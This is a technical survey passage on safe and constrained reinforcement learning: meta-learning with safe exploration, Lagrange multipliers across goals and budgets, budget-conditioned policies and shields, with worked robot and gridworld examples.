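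They also argue that cumulative costs degrade gradually under a mismatch, while strict safety may not, since a policy that never leaves the safe region on the simplified model can leave it on the full one. Any mismatch can indeed remove the certainty of staying safe, but by their own theorem the probability of staying safe declines in proportion to the tracking error.

In the experiment, a simulated quadrotor flew towards a goal on the edge of the safe region. The researchers trained one policy with a failure tolerance of 0.025 and combined it with controllers of varying stiffness and damping, making 100 flights with each. Violations occurred only with controllers that were both soft and poorly damped, which also tracked the command worst. This supports the predicted trend but does not test the formula's numbers. The simulated equations of motion contain no noise, so even a tiny gap in tilt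 makes the next velocity certain to differ, and no finite q exists. The other controllers had no failures in 100 flights each. By the 3/n rule, this only shows that their failure rates are below about 3%, and that bound is slightly higher than the 2.5% the policy was trained to meet.

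## Staying within the constraint while adapting to a new task

A robot that keeps learning on a new task can start with a cautious policy and move to more rewarding ones as it finds out which task it has. Under safe exploration, every policy it tries must stay within the budget. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that an agent can do this if some single policy is safe on every task it could receive, and they work out how much data it needs.

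The setting is meta-learning, in which an agent practises on many tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. The tasks come from a distribution that the designer can sample but does not know. Training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm and the agent can query any state and action. The agent then receives one new task from the same distribution but is not told which one it is. From then on it can only run policies and record what happens.

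### Training: a covering set and one safe policy

The training algorithm prepares a list of candidate policies and one safe policy to fall back on.

1. It draws N tasks and selects a smaller covering set from them. At each turn it adds the task that has the most uncovered tasks within a distance r, and it stops when only a small share remain uncovered. The distance is the one used for the simulation lemma.
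2. It checks whether N is large enough to show that the set covers the whole distribution and not just the sample. If not, it doubles N and starts again.
3. For each task in the covering set, it computes a near-optimal policy. These policies are the candidates, and they need only relaxed feasibility.
4. It finds one policy that stays at least ξ under budget on every task in the covering set, for instance by repeatedly improving the current policy on the task where it does worst.
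5. It records the reward and cost of each candidate on its own task, and those of the safe policy on all of them.

The size of the covering set depends on how varied the tasks are. The covering number C measures this variety. It is the smallest number m for which some choice of m tasks satisfies

P(a new task is within r of one of the m tasks) ≥ 1 − δ

The algorithm's covering set is at most about ln(1/δ) times as large as C. If the tasks differ in one normally distributed factor with standard deviation σ, C grows as σ√ln(1/δ)/r. If k factors vary independently and uniformly, C grows as (1/r)ᵏ.

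The proof requires r to be at most ξ/(8L + 18), where L is the constant from the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, r can be no larger than 1/1,538. If only road friction varies, on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier, about 769 evenly spaced tasks are enough. If three such factors vary, the number rises to about 455 million. A safe policy alone needed only 857,000 tasks, because it did not have to be near-optimal.

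### Testing: raising the weight on a candidate

On the new task, the agent first selects the candidate policy with the highest predicted reward. This policy may be over budget here, so before each trip the agent randomly chooses either the candidate, with probability α, or the safe policy, and follows that choice for the whole trip. At the start, α is zero.

After each trip, the agent compares its average reward and cost so far with the values predicted during training for this mixture. If either differs by more than chance and the covering distance together can explain, the agent discards the candidate and begins again with the next best. If both stay within that margin for long enough, it raises α. The agent can discard a candidate without following it, because each candidate also comes with a prediction of how the safe policy will perform on its task.

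The first increase has to allow for the worst, since the agent has not yet tried the candidate. Suppose γ = 0.9 and costs lie between −1 and 1 per step, so that the candidate could be as much as 10 units over budget. Suppose also that the safe policy should leave 1 unit unused, and that the trips so far confirm at least half of that. Ignoring the small error from the covering distance, the mixture is certain to be feasible if

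(1 − α) × 0.5 ≥ α × 10, which means α ≤ 1/21

or about 5%. Once the mixture has run at this weight, its measured cost limits how bad the candidate can be, and this makes room for a slightly higher weight. Each later increase multiplies the odds of following the safe policy by about two thirds. They start at 20 to 1, so eight further increases make the candidate the more likely choice, and thirteen bring its share above 90%.

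The waiting times between increases are long. With the same numbers, δ = 0.05 and ten million planned trips, the formula requires about 66,000 trips before the first increase. Later stages take longer if the candidate uses its whole budget, because the required number of trips grows with the inverse square of the mixture's unused budget.

The guarantee covers only the mixture's expected cost, so the candidate that the robot follows on 5% of trips may itself exceed the budget.

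### The theorem and the sample bound

With probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, every policy the agent tries on the new task is feasible, and its total shortfall in reward over K trips, compared with the best feasible policy, is at most of order

√(CK) / ((1−γ)²ξ) + rK / ((1−γ)³ξ)

leaving out logarithms. The first term grows more slowly than K, so its contribution per trip shrinks. The second does not shrink, because the covering set contains only an approximation of the new task.

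The failure probability includes the chance that the new task resembles nothing in the covering set. The theorem therefore guarantees safety on all but a small share of tasks, even though it assumes that a policy safe on all of them exists. The theorem is more useful for showing how the quantities scale than as a practical procedure. If C is 1,000, the failure probability is about 88δ, so getting it down to 5% requires δ ≈ 0.0006. The number of simulated training tasks grows as C/δ², which is about three billion here.

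The sample bound follows from the shortfall because the agent returns an equal mixture of all K policies it ran, and the shortfall of that mixture equals the average shortfall per trip.

1. The first term, divided by K, falls to a tolerance ε once K reaches C/((1−γ)⁴ξ²ε²) trips.
2. Each trip lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps, which gives C/((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²) samples in total.
3. The second term, divided by K, is ε when r = ξε(1−γ)³, so C has to be the covering number at that distance.

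A smaller margin therefore raises the bound through both ξ² and the covering number. If a single factor varies uniformly, C is proportional to 1/r, so halving the margin multiplies the bound by eight instead of four, and each additional varying factor doubles this multiplier.

Without a training phase, the best comparable method that Ni and Kamgarpour cite needs S²A/((1−γ)⁶ξ²ε²) samples for a task with S states and A actions. Training therefore helps when C is well below S²A/(1−γ), which is about 96,000 for a grid of 49 cells with four actions at γ = 0.9. When many factors vary uniformly, C can easily exceed that, and training on other tasks then helps little.

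### What the constraint adds

The algorithm builds on one for tasks without constraints, from *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Both algorithms collect candidates in training and eliminate them one by one on the new task, but the earlier one runs each candidate outright, since running the wrong one only loses some reward.

The pretrained agent's total shortfall over K trips is of order √(CK), where C is the number of tasks needed to cover all but a small share of the distribution. Without prior training, the shortfall would be of order √(SAHK), where H is the number of steps per trip. The reduction can be large when a few tasks make up most of the distribution. If the most common task has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on, seven tasks cover 99% of cases, however many states each has. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound of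 the same order.

The constrained shortfall depends on C and K in the same way, but a division by the safety margin ξ comes in. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid it. For some distributions of tasks, any method needs at least

C / ((1−γ)⁵ξ²ε²)

samples, up to logarithms, to return a policy that is both feasible and within ε of the best. This matches their algorithm's sample bound. The proof extends the lower bound for a single task to a family in which each task makes a different site very slightly better. The learner has to find out which task it is in, and all the tasks are too far apart for one to stand in for another.

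This lower bound applies even to a learner that has a simulator of the new task and can violate the constraint freely while learning, as long as its final policy is feasible. The algorithm achieves the same rate while staying within the feasible set throughout learning. On the hardest families, safe exploration therefore adds at most a logarithmic factor, and the rest comes from requiring the final policy to be strictly feasible.

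A variant without safe exploration supports the same conclusion. If the agent runs each candidate directly, both its total reward shortfall and its total violation grow as √(CK)/(1−γ), apart from the error due to the covering distance. The same calculation then gives C/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for relaxed feasibility. Strict feasibility needs 1/((1−γ)²ξ²) times as many, the same factor as for a single task, so meta-learning replaces the number of state-action pairs with the covering number but doesn't change this factor.

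The benefit of prior training is also limited for a reason unrelated to constraints. Ye and colleagues show that for some families of tasks, even exact knowledge of the task distribution cannot reduce the total shortfall by more than a factor of 16 once K is large enough. The information the agent has from training is fixed, while the precision it needs keeps increasing, so eventually most of its information comes from the new task.

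### The gridworld experiment

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their algorithm on a 7×7 grid, where an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal. Once it reaches the goal, it receives a reward of 10 at every step. Entering a marked cell in the third or fifth column incurs a cost of 10. The tasks differ only in a noise level i between 0 and 0.5. The agent makes its intended move with probability 1 − i and otherwise moves at random. At low noise, the best policy takes a shortcut through the fourth column, between the marked cells. At higher noise, it takes the longer route around the edge.

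The budget was 1.5, with γ = 0.9. An entry four steps into a run counts 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6 toward it after discounting, so a policy can stay within the budget and still make such an entry on about 23% of runs.

The safe policy was easy to find in this case because any policy that is feasible at the highest noise level is also feasible at every lower one. The researchers therefore used the best policy for the highest level, i = 0.5. They then drew ten test tasks from the training distribution, a bell curve centred on 0.3, and compared their algorithm with three others that started from the same safe policy. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Zhu, 2025) introduced the only one of the three that also uses a training phase. The other two learn the new task without one. DOPE+ builds a model of the task, and LB-SGD improves the policy directly from the results of its runs.

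All four methods stayed within the budget throughout. The new algorithm's total reward shortfall was about 50% lower than the best competitor's, which supports the claim that training speeds up adaptation. The evidence on safety is weaker. With no violations in ten tasks, violations could still occur on as many as 26% of tasks, at 95% confidence. The experiment also varied only one factor, in a way that guaranteed that one policy would be safe on every task.

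### When no single policy is safe on every task

Suppose the robot's road forks, and both branches lead to the address. In half of the tasks, a hidden hazard is on the left branch, and in the other half it is on the right. The robot cannot tell which kind of task it has, and entering the hazard always counts as a violation.

Suppose a policy must pass the fork and goes left with probability p. Its violation rate is p when the hazard is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right. At least one of these rates is 1/2 or more, so no single policy can stay within a budget of 0.10 on both kinds of task. Each kind of task still has a policy that never violates the constraint. The weaker version of the safety margin is therefore positive, but the stronger version, which the theorem requires, is not.

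This changes if the robot is allowed to wait. A robot that never passes the fork never violates the constraint, so its margin is the full 0.10, but it earns no reward. A robot that passes on a share w of trips still has a violation rate of at least w/2 on one kind of task, so to stay within the 0.10 limit it can pass on at most 20% of trips.

Waiting satisfies the theorem's assumption, but the robot can learn which task it has only by risking some of the violations its limit allows. Waiting cannot distinguish the two candidates, "go left" and "go right", because a robot that waits gets the same result under both. The robot can, however, try the left branch on up to one trip in ten. Even if all those trips end in the hazard, its violation rate is only 0.10, and a single attempt reveals which task it has. If the limit were zero, as it would be for a lethal hazard, the robot could not make that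 attempt. The margin would be zero, the theorem would not apply, and the robot would wait at the fork forever.

Ye and colleagues show that opposed tasks also limit reward. When tasks have opposite best actions, no policy can be near-optimal on all of them without any practice on the new task. A cautious policy can avoid violations by waiting, but it can't recover the lost reward that way.

If a sign at the fork shows where the hazard is, the conflict disappears. The sign becomes part of the state, so the single policy "take the branch the sign marks as clear" avoids violations on both kinds of task. A goal-conditioned policy already receives the address as an input, so differences between addresses don't cause this conflict. The assumption is hard to satisfy only when tasks differ in something the agent cannot observe, such as ice or an unannounced road closure.

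The robot may also pick up clues as it drives, a case between having a clear sign and having no information. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* handles this case with a policy that depends on both the agent's physical state and its current belief about its task. For each combination of state, belief and action, the method estimates the probability of never entering an unsafe region. At the fork, if the hazard is equally likely to be on either side, this probability is 0.5 for going right and 1 for waiting. If a clue then proves that the hazard is on the left, the probability for going right rises to 1. The policy therefore does not have to choose actions that would be safe on every task regardless of the evidence.

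The theory assumes exact beliefs, but the practical algorithm approximates them with a neural network, so the theorems do not guarantee the trained agent's safety. In one test, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, with 100 targets for training and 30 others for testing. Its violations stayed near zero, while a method based on Lagrange multipliers reduced violations but not to near zero. However, the speed limit was the same on every task, so a robot standing still would have been safe on all of them. The agent had to infer what would earn reward, but it never had to infer the location of a hazard that moved from task to task.

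### Earlier methods and what they guarantee

Some earlier work on adapting safely was purely experimental. *MESA* uses recorded examples of safe and unsafe behaviour from many environments to learn how to estimate the risk of a violation in a new one. In three simulated control problems, it reduced violations in unseen environments by up to half. Later methods have proofs of different guarantees.

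*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023), for example, adapts its starting policy with Constrained Policy Optimization, which replaces each update with a simpler convex problem that is accurate for small changes to the policy. It trains the starting policy by differentiating through the solutions of these problems. The table follows the classification by Ni and Kamgarpour.

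| Method | Starting policy | Policy after adaptation | Every policy tried on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues | within budget in expectation over tasks | violation bounded on average over tasks | no guarantee |
| Cho and Sun | within budget in expectation over tasks | within budget on the new task | no guarantee |
| Xu and Zhu | within budget on each task | within budget on the new task | within budget, if the agent knows the new task |
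| Ni and Kamgarpour | within budget on each task, with high probability | within budget on the new task, with high probability | within budget, with high probability, on an unknown task |

Khattar and colleagues study an agent that meets T tasks one after another and takes M learning steps on each. Between tasks, it adjusts the policy and the step size with which it will begin the next one. In the simplest case, where the agent finds out the optimal policy after finishing each task, the average violation is at most of order

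√( (ln T)/T + D² ) / √M

Here D measures how far the tasks' optimal policies lie from the best common starting policy. More tasks shrink the first term but not D, so beyond a certain point only more learning on each task helps. The same expression bounds the average shortfall in reward, so this analysis gives no reason to expect constraint satisfaction to generalize worse than reward.

Xu and Zhu require the starting policy to be safe on every task, so the fork is a problem for their method too. Each adaptation step solves a constrained problem in closed form. If the starting policy is feasible and the step is small enough, the new policy is also feasible and earns at least as much reward.

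Their theorem lets the designer trade safety against reward. The adapted policy exceeds its budget by at most B − s on any task, where B depends on the task distribution and the designer chooses s between 0 and B. Its average reward is close to that of the best policies under a budget tightened by s. Setting s = B gives strict feasibility, while s = 0 allows comparison with the true optimum but also a violation as large as B. This is the same tradeoff between strict and relaxed feasibility, and it can be severe because B contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

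The guarantee that every adapted policy is safe also assumes that the agent knows the new task well enough to calculate the effect of each step. In practice, it has to estimate this effect from trajectories. The experiments covered simulated walking robots and collision avoidance. They tracked the highest cost on any test task, which checks a guarantee about every task better than an average would. *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports strict compliance with the constraints, with training up to 70% faster and testing up to 50% faster than existing methods.

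Those results may depend on how much data the agent can collect. The paper on the belief-based method left all three earlier approaches out of its comparison because they did not perform satisfactorily within the number of interactions allowed.

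## Lagrangian methods on new goals and new budgets

An agent that cannot practise on its new task needs a policy that already accounts for the constraint. Most designers train such a policy with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which puts a price on each unit of cost. The agent then maximizes

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

and training alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current price. The second, called the dual update, changes the price:

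λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy is over budget and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

The delivery robot with a budget of 0.2 collisions can take the alley (reward 10, 0.5 collisions), take the boulevard (reward 6, 0.1 collisions) or stay parked (reward 0, 0.05 collisions). Suppose λ starts at 9.5 and η is 10. The alley is then worth 10 − 9.5 × 0.5 = 5.25 and the boulevard 6 − 9.5 × 0.1 = 5.05, so the robot takes the alley. This exceeds the budget by 0.3, so λ rises to 12.5. The boulevard is now the better choice, and because it is 0.1 under budget, λ falls by 1 with each update, to 11.5, then 10.5, then back to 9.5.

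The robot takes the alley in one round out of four, which matches the best feasible mixture and averages 0.2 collisions and a reward of 7. But no individual policy achieves these averages. If training stops on an alley round, the operator deploys a robot with two and a half times the permitted collisions. The last-iterate methods of Ding and colleagues address this by making the final policy itself converge.

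### What zero duality gap guarantees

For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below J\*, the best feasible reward, because the multiplier term never lowers L for a feasible policy. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest D(λ) and J\*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain et al., 2019) proves that this gap is zero for constrained MDPs if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2022) uses this result as a lemma.

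For the robot, L is 10 − 0.3λ for the alley, 6 + 0.1λ for the boulevard and 0.15λ for parking. The largest of the three is smallest at λ = 10, where it equals J\* = 7. If the robot had to take the same route every time, the best feasible reward would be 6, leaving a gap of 1. Mixing policies closes this gap because reward and cost are both linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and mixing averages those frequencies.

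The result lets a designer search for the right multiplier λ instead of searching among feasible policies, without losing reward. However, a policy that is optimal at that multiplier may still violate the constraint. At λ = 10, for example, taking the alley every time scores as well as the best feasible mixture, which is the scalarization fallacy again. The theorem also covers the set of all policies, while a neural network can represent only some of them, and it assumes that training finds the true maximum at each multiplier.

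If the budget limits average cost over the training goals, λ is the right weight on cost only for meeting that average. It doesn't ensure that the policy stays within the budget on any particular goal.

### One price for many goals

Suppose an agent chooses how much risk x ≥ 0 to take on each trip. On a goal of type a, risk x earns a reward of ax − x²/2, so a larger a makes risk more rewarding. With a penalty of λ per unit of risk, the agent maximizes ax − x²/2 − λx and picks x = a − λ, or zero if that is negative.

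Half of the training goals have a = 1 and half have a = 3. The budget is an average risk of 1. With λ = 0, the agent takes risks of 1 and 3, which average 2. The dual update settles at λ = 1, where the risks are 0 and 2, which average 1.

| Goal | Risk with λ = 1 | Reward | Risk with λ(a) = max(0, a − 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a = 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| a = 4, held out | 3 | 7.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

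With a shared Lagrange multiplier, the second training goal has twice the budgeted risk and the held-out goal has three times the budgeted risk. The optimization worked correctly, because the budget limits only the average risk across training goals. The agent can therefore take more risk on the goals where doing so adds the most reward, and its average training reward is 2, compared with 1.5 when each goal must meet the budget separately. If the designer wanted every goal to stay within the budget, an average constraint was the wrong one to specify.

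A shared multiplier of λ = 3 would be high enough for the held-out goal, but the agent would then take no risk on either training goal and get no reward from them. A multiplier that depends on the goal, λ(a) = max(0, a − 1), keeps the risk at 1 on all three goals, but this function must itself generalize. Training only determines its values at a = 1, where it should be 0, and at a = 3, where it should be 2. A network that continues the straight line through those points gives the correct multiplier of 3 at a = 4, but one that levels off at 2 leaves the agent with a risk of 2. Any error in the multiplier produces an equal error in risk, and dual updates cannot correct it because they stop when training ends. The same is true when the context is a new patient, as in the diabetes benchmark.

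Another option is to penalize only the risk above the limit on each goal, so that the agent maximizes ax − x²/2 − λ max(0, x − 1). A single λ of 3 now keeps the risk at exactly 1 on all three goals, so the agent still uses all the permitted risk on the easy ones. This is called an exact penalty, and it works whenever λ is at least as large as the largest multiplier any goal requires. Setting λ = 2 would be enough for the training goals, but the held-out goal would again have a risk of 2. The designer therefore has to set λ higher than training seems to require, without knowing how much higher.

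### New goals and new budgets

A new budget poses a different problem from a new goal. If the operator lowers the average budget in the example from 1 to 0.5 and keeps the same two goals, λ has to rise from 1 to 2. A policy trained with λ = 1 would still take an average risk of 1, twice the new limit.

A policy that stays within a budget of 0.5 also stays within a budget of 0.7, so an operator who has no policy for 0.7 can safely use the stricter one and lose only some reward. Goals aren't ordered this way, so a policy for one goal is not a safe substitute for a policy for another. Success on unseen budgets is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed on unseen goals.

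Cao and colleagues train one policy to reach goals and another to get away from danger. Feng and colleagues reuse old policies on new goals. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy several budgets as inputs and tests it on combinations absent from training. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that learns from its own record of earlier attempts. None of the four papers proves that the policy stays within budget on held-out cases.

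| Method | What is new at test | What the authors prove about cost | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | random goals and obstacle positions, with no separate held-out set | nothing | average cost within the limit in 9 of 14 settings |
| Feng and colleagues | rewards and goals, with the same dynamics | a bound on reward and cost combined | generally fewer failures than other transfer methods |
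| Ni and colleagues | budget combinations, on the same tasks | a bound that depends on assumed error rates | all budgets met on nine tasks |
| Moeini and colleagues | goals and layouts, with budgets from the training range | feasibility if training settles at a fixed point | nearly all episodes within budget |

### A separate policy for recovery

Cao and colleagues train a robot arm only on recorded data. This makes a Lagrange multiplier less reliable, because the algorithm has to estimate the cost of actions that may not appear in the data. If those estimates are too low, the multiplier stays too low as well.

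Their method therefore divides the work between two policies.

1. The goal policy imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led quickly to a goal. To get more examples, the algorithm relabels trajectories, treating a position that the arm happened to reach as if it had been the goal all along.
2. The recovery policy learns from successful trajectories that violated the constraint on the way, since these show how to get out of an unsafe area and still finish. A large Lagrange multiplier penalizes its expected cost.
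3. A cost network estimates the future cost of the action that the goal policy proposes. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

The tests used four simulated tasks: reaching, pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing an object, each with an obstacle in a random position. The limit was an average cost of 1.5 per episode. The researchers varied the shares of data from an expert and from a random policy, which gave 14 settings in all. The two-policy method averaged a cost of 1.216 and reached the goal in 72.6% of episodes. A goal-conditioned baseline with a Lagrange multiplier averaged 4.281, almost three times the limit, and succeeded about 65% of the time. Its multiplier started at 10, a deliberately high value.

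The average of 1.216 does not show some violations. In five settings, the new method's cost was above 1.5, with a maximum of about 2.5. In all five, at least 80% of the data came from the random policy, so an operator with poor data could not rely on the average.

Even with a perfect cost network, the switch would not guarantee that the arm stays within its budget. The rule compares the threshold with expected future cost and ignores the cost already incurred. If the arm has used 1.4 of its budget of 1.5 and its expected future cost is another 1.4, the goal policy stays in control. The published formula for expected future cost also stops counting at the first violation, so the estimate cannot exceed 1. A threshold of 1.5 would never trigger the switch, so the experiments presumably used a lower one.

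Cao and colleagues also built a simulation of a real Panda arm pushing an object past an obstacle. Their policy succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials with an average cost of 0.978, compared with 78.3% and 1.493 for a method that ignores cost. They then ran the policy on the physical arm without retraining, as a demonstration, but did not measure its performance.

### Reusing old policies on a new goal

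Feng and colleagues' SFT-CoP starts from a library of policies trained on earlier tasks. It assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that every task's reward and cost are weighted sums of the same features. For the delivery robot, these features might be arrival at each address, minutes on the road and collisions. Changing the destination then means changing the weights, but the method cannot handle an address that has no feature of its own.

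For each old policy, the agent learns successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows that policy. The sum of these totals, weighted by the new task's reward weights, is the old policy's expected reward on that task. Using the cost weights instead gives its expected cost. The robot can therefore calculate how many collisions an old route would cause without driving it again.

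In each state, the agent compares all actions under all old policies and takes the action with the highest

expected reward − λ × expected cost

The result can be better than any single old policy because the agent may follow one old policy on the first street and another on the next.

The multiplier λ has to suit the new task, but finding it by ordinary training would defeat the purpose of transfer. Feng and colleagues instead run the dual update on the library of old policies. They pick the policy with the best weighted score at the current λ, raise λ if that policy is over budget on the new task, lower it if the policy is under budget, and repeat with shrinking steps. (The printed formula has the reward value in place of the cost value, evidently a misprint.) They prove that λ converges to the right value for mixtures of the old policies if at least one such mixture is feasible. The robot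 would find λ = 10 if its library contained both the alley and the boulevard. If the library contained only the alley, no mixture would be feasible and λ would rise forever.

Without a constraint, the policy-improvement theorem for successor features guarantees that the combined policy is about as good as the best policy in the library. The constrained version instead limits how far the new policy's weighted value can fall below that of the true optimum. The limit, B, grows with

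- the difference between the new task's reward weights and those of the most similar old task;
- the difference between their cost weights, each multiplied by its task's price;
- the error in λ;
- the errors in the estimated successor features.

All of these except part of the effect of a difference in price are multiplied by 2/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

A small B does not make the policy feasible, because reward can make up for excess cost. Taking the alley every time has a weighted value of 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7. That equals the optimum, so B could be zero, and yet the robot has 0.5 collisions per trip. For a policy π, the theorem implies only that

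C(π) − d ≤ (J(π) − J\* + B)/λ

For the alley this gives (10 − 7 + 0)/10 = 0.3, which equals its excess. Raising λ lowers the bound at first, but B contains the error in λ, so the bound never reaches zero, however large λ is.

Feng and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms with traps, where the agent met 128 tasks in turn. Only the reward changed between tasks, because the objects in the rooms took on different values. Estimating λ for each new task led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and updating the estimate more often reduced failures further. The agent took random actions to explore 12% of the time. When the researchers switched these off after task 64, failures almost stopped, so most of them seem to have come from exploration rather than poor transfer.

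In a second test, which held out goals explicitly, a simulated two-link arm was trained on four target positions and tested on eight others, in a workspace with six circular unsafe regions. Half of the targets in each set were at the centre of an unsafe region. The arm could not reach these safely, but because its reward fell gradually with distance, it could still earn 0.76 of a possible 1 at each step by stopping at the edge of the region. This tests the tradeoff between reward and cost well, because a policy that went to one of these targets would violate the constraint at every step it spent there. The results are given as learning curves, which don't show how often the arm met the budget on the eight test targets.

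### The budget as an input

If the operator may change the budget, a fixed λ is not enough, and retraining for every new budget is slow. The policy can instead take the budget as an input, as goal-conditioned policies do with the goal. In 2023 Yao, Liu and colleagues introduced an early version of this approach, constraint-conditioned policy optimization (CCPO). It trained on a few budgets and estimated the reward and constraint cost of policies under other budgets, so that one policy could serve a range of them.

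The Constrained Decision Transformer, also from 2023, learns from recorded trajectories and has no Lagrange multiplier. During training, its inputs include the reward and cost that each trajectory went on to accumulate. At test time, the operator enters a target reward and a cost budget instead. Every cost the agent incurs reduces the budget, and the policy chooses each action based on the amount remaining.

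If the operator sets a target reward higher than the budget allows, the policy may pursue the reward and ignore the budget. Realistic targets are also harder to identify when there are several budgets. CORMA, the system of Ni and colleagues, chooses the target automatically. For each constraint, a network learns to predict how much reward is achievable at low cost, using the highest-reward fifth of the trajectories in the lower-cost half of the data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance. Another network, the router, weights these predictions, and the system combines them into one target, giving more influence to predictions with low variance.

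The combined target lies between the networks' predictions, so it may be too high for the strictest constraint. Suppose the collision network predicts a reward of 10 with variance 4, the speed network predicts 4 with variance 1, and the router weights them equally. The combined mean is (10/4 + 4/1)/(1/4 + 1/1) = 5.2, which is more than the 4 that the speed network predicts is achievable. The router can learn to avoid such cases, but the formula does not rule them out.

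Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on simulated robots with three simultaneous budgets: one for collisions or crossing a boundary, one for driving too fast and one for driving too slowly. They report the highest of the three ratios of cost to budget, so a value of 1 or less means the policy met all three budgets. On nine tasks with budget combinations up to 5% away from any in the data, CORMA averaged 0.97 and met every budget on every task. A version of the Constrained Decision Transformer adapted to several constraints averaged 1.85 and exceeded at least one budget on every task, though it earned slightly more reward (85.2 against 82.4 on a scale of 100).

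When budgets change by only 5%, a policy that doesn't adjust to them could still come close to passing. In the main comparison, on budgets from the data, CORMA used between 89% and 98% of its most heavily used budget. A policy that used 95% of each old budget would use exactly 100% of each new one if all were cut by 5% and it didn't adjust. Some of the changes also loosened budgets, and a policy that met the old budgets would still meet looser ones. The Transformer had already exceeded its budgets on all eight three-constraint tasks in the main comparison, so its failure at 1.85 is only partly a failure to generalize.

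Two experiments with larger shifts are more informative. In the first, the researchers changed the budgets by up to 15% on one task, a drone flying in a circle, and CORMA still kept each cost within its limit. In the second, on 12 tasks, they removed every trajectory that met all the target budgets, so the policy had no complete example to copy. CORMA met the budgets on all 12, with an average ratio of 0.97, while the adapted Transformer averaged 1.52. The second result is better evidence that the policy can combine safe behaviour from different trajectories, though the robots and tasks were the same as in training.

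CORMA's theorem compares its cost with that of an ideal feasible policy. If the two policies choose differently with probability at most ξ at each step, and there are no other errors, the costs over T steps differ by at most

2c_max [Tξ + T(T−1)ξ/2]

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. With T = 100, ξ = 0.001 and c_max = 1, this comes to about 10 units of cost. The full bound adds similar terms for errors in the predicted reward and the remaining budgets. Ni and colleagues assume limits on all these errors for unseen budgets and do not derive them from the training data, so the theorem describes how errors accumulate but cannot certify a particular policy.

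### Learning a new task from its history

Moeini and colleagues study in-context learning, in which the agent adapts by using its record of earlier episodes, without changing its parameters. The agent also receives the remaining budget as input, so one agent has to handle new goals and different budgets. They call the training method SCARED.

The constraint is that expected cost must stay within the budget in every episode on the new task, the first as well as the fiftieth. The obvious approach would use a separate multiplier for each episode, but these would receive uneven amounts of training and make it unstable. A single ordinary multiplier would penalize cost even in episodes that were within budget. SCARED uses one multiplier and applies it only to episodes over budget, the same device that kept all three goals at a risk of 1 in the earlier example. The dual update follows the worst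 episode:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (highest episode cost − d))

so a cheap episode cannot offset an expensive one.

Moeini and colleagues prove that at any fixed point, meaning a pair of a policy and a multiplier that neither step would change, the policy is feasible in every episode and earns the highest reward a feasible policy can. The proof assumes a zero duality gap and exact maximization over policies. They leave open whether training converges to a fixed point. The theorem also doesn't relate training tasks to different test tasks, so the evidence that the constraint generalizes is entirely experimental.

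The main test was a 9×9 grid with 25 obstacles, in which the agent could see its own position but not the goal or the obstacles. It started at the centre and had 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on each task. Goals and obstacles were more likely to be near the centre in training and near the edge at test. Many earlier experiments instead held out some goals at random. An agent can often reach such a goal by interpolating between the training goals around it, which is much easier than going further out than it had to in training.

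The training and test distributions of obstacles differ substantially but still overlap. Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as a parameter α goes to infinity, but the experiments used α = 0.5. With the paper's ordinary distance, the central cell was about 17 times as likely as a corner cell to hold an obstacle in training, and the ratio was reversed at test. The agent could therefore have met obstacles near the edge in training, but less often.

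On the new layouts, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell as the history grew, in the grid and in versions with simulated robots. The highest episode cost followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. Reward also rose with the budget, so the agent was responding to the budget, not just being cautious. An agent trained to imitate the learning histories of a Lagrangian method did fairly well in the grid but could not reduce its cost in the robot versions. The safe meta-learning method of Xu and Zhu, which updates its parameters on each new task, did not adjust its behaviour to the budget.

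The test budgets fell within the training range. In the grid, budgets ranged from 1 to 15 in training and from 1 to 10 at test, and in the robot versions they ranged from 10 to 50 in both. The experiments therefore show generalization to new goals and layouts at budgets like those in training. In the tasks with hidden obstacles, the budgets always allowed some collisions. An agent that discovers obstacles only by stepping on them would have to stand still to be sure of meeting a budget of zero.

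## Shields that filter unsafe actions whatever the goal

A shield blocks or replaces risky actions before the robot executes them. A Lagrange multiplier only makes those actions less attractive, so a new goal may offer enough reward to make them worthwhile again. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shielding in 2018 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield monitors the learner's actions and corrects one only if it would break a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.

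### Computing a shield

The designer needs a safety rule and a model of the dynamics. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the rule. Some rules, such as "after a warning light, stay below walking pace until the end of the street", require memory. So the designer translates the rule into a small automaton that tracks how close the robot has come to breaking it, and adds the automaton's state to the robot's own. Breaking the rule then always means reaching one of a known set of bad states.

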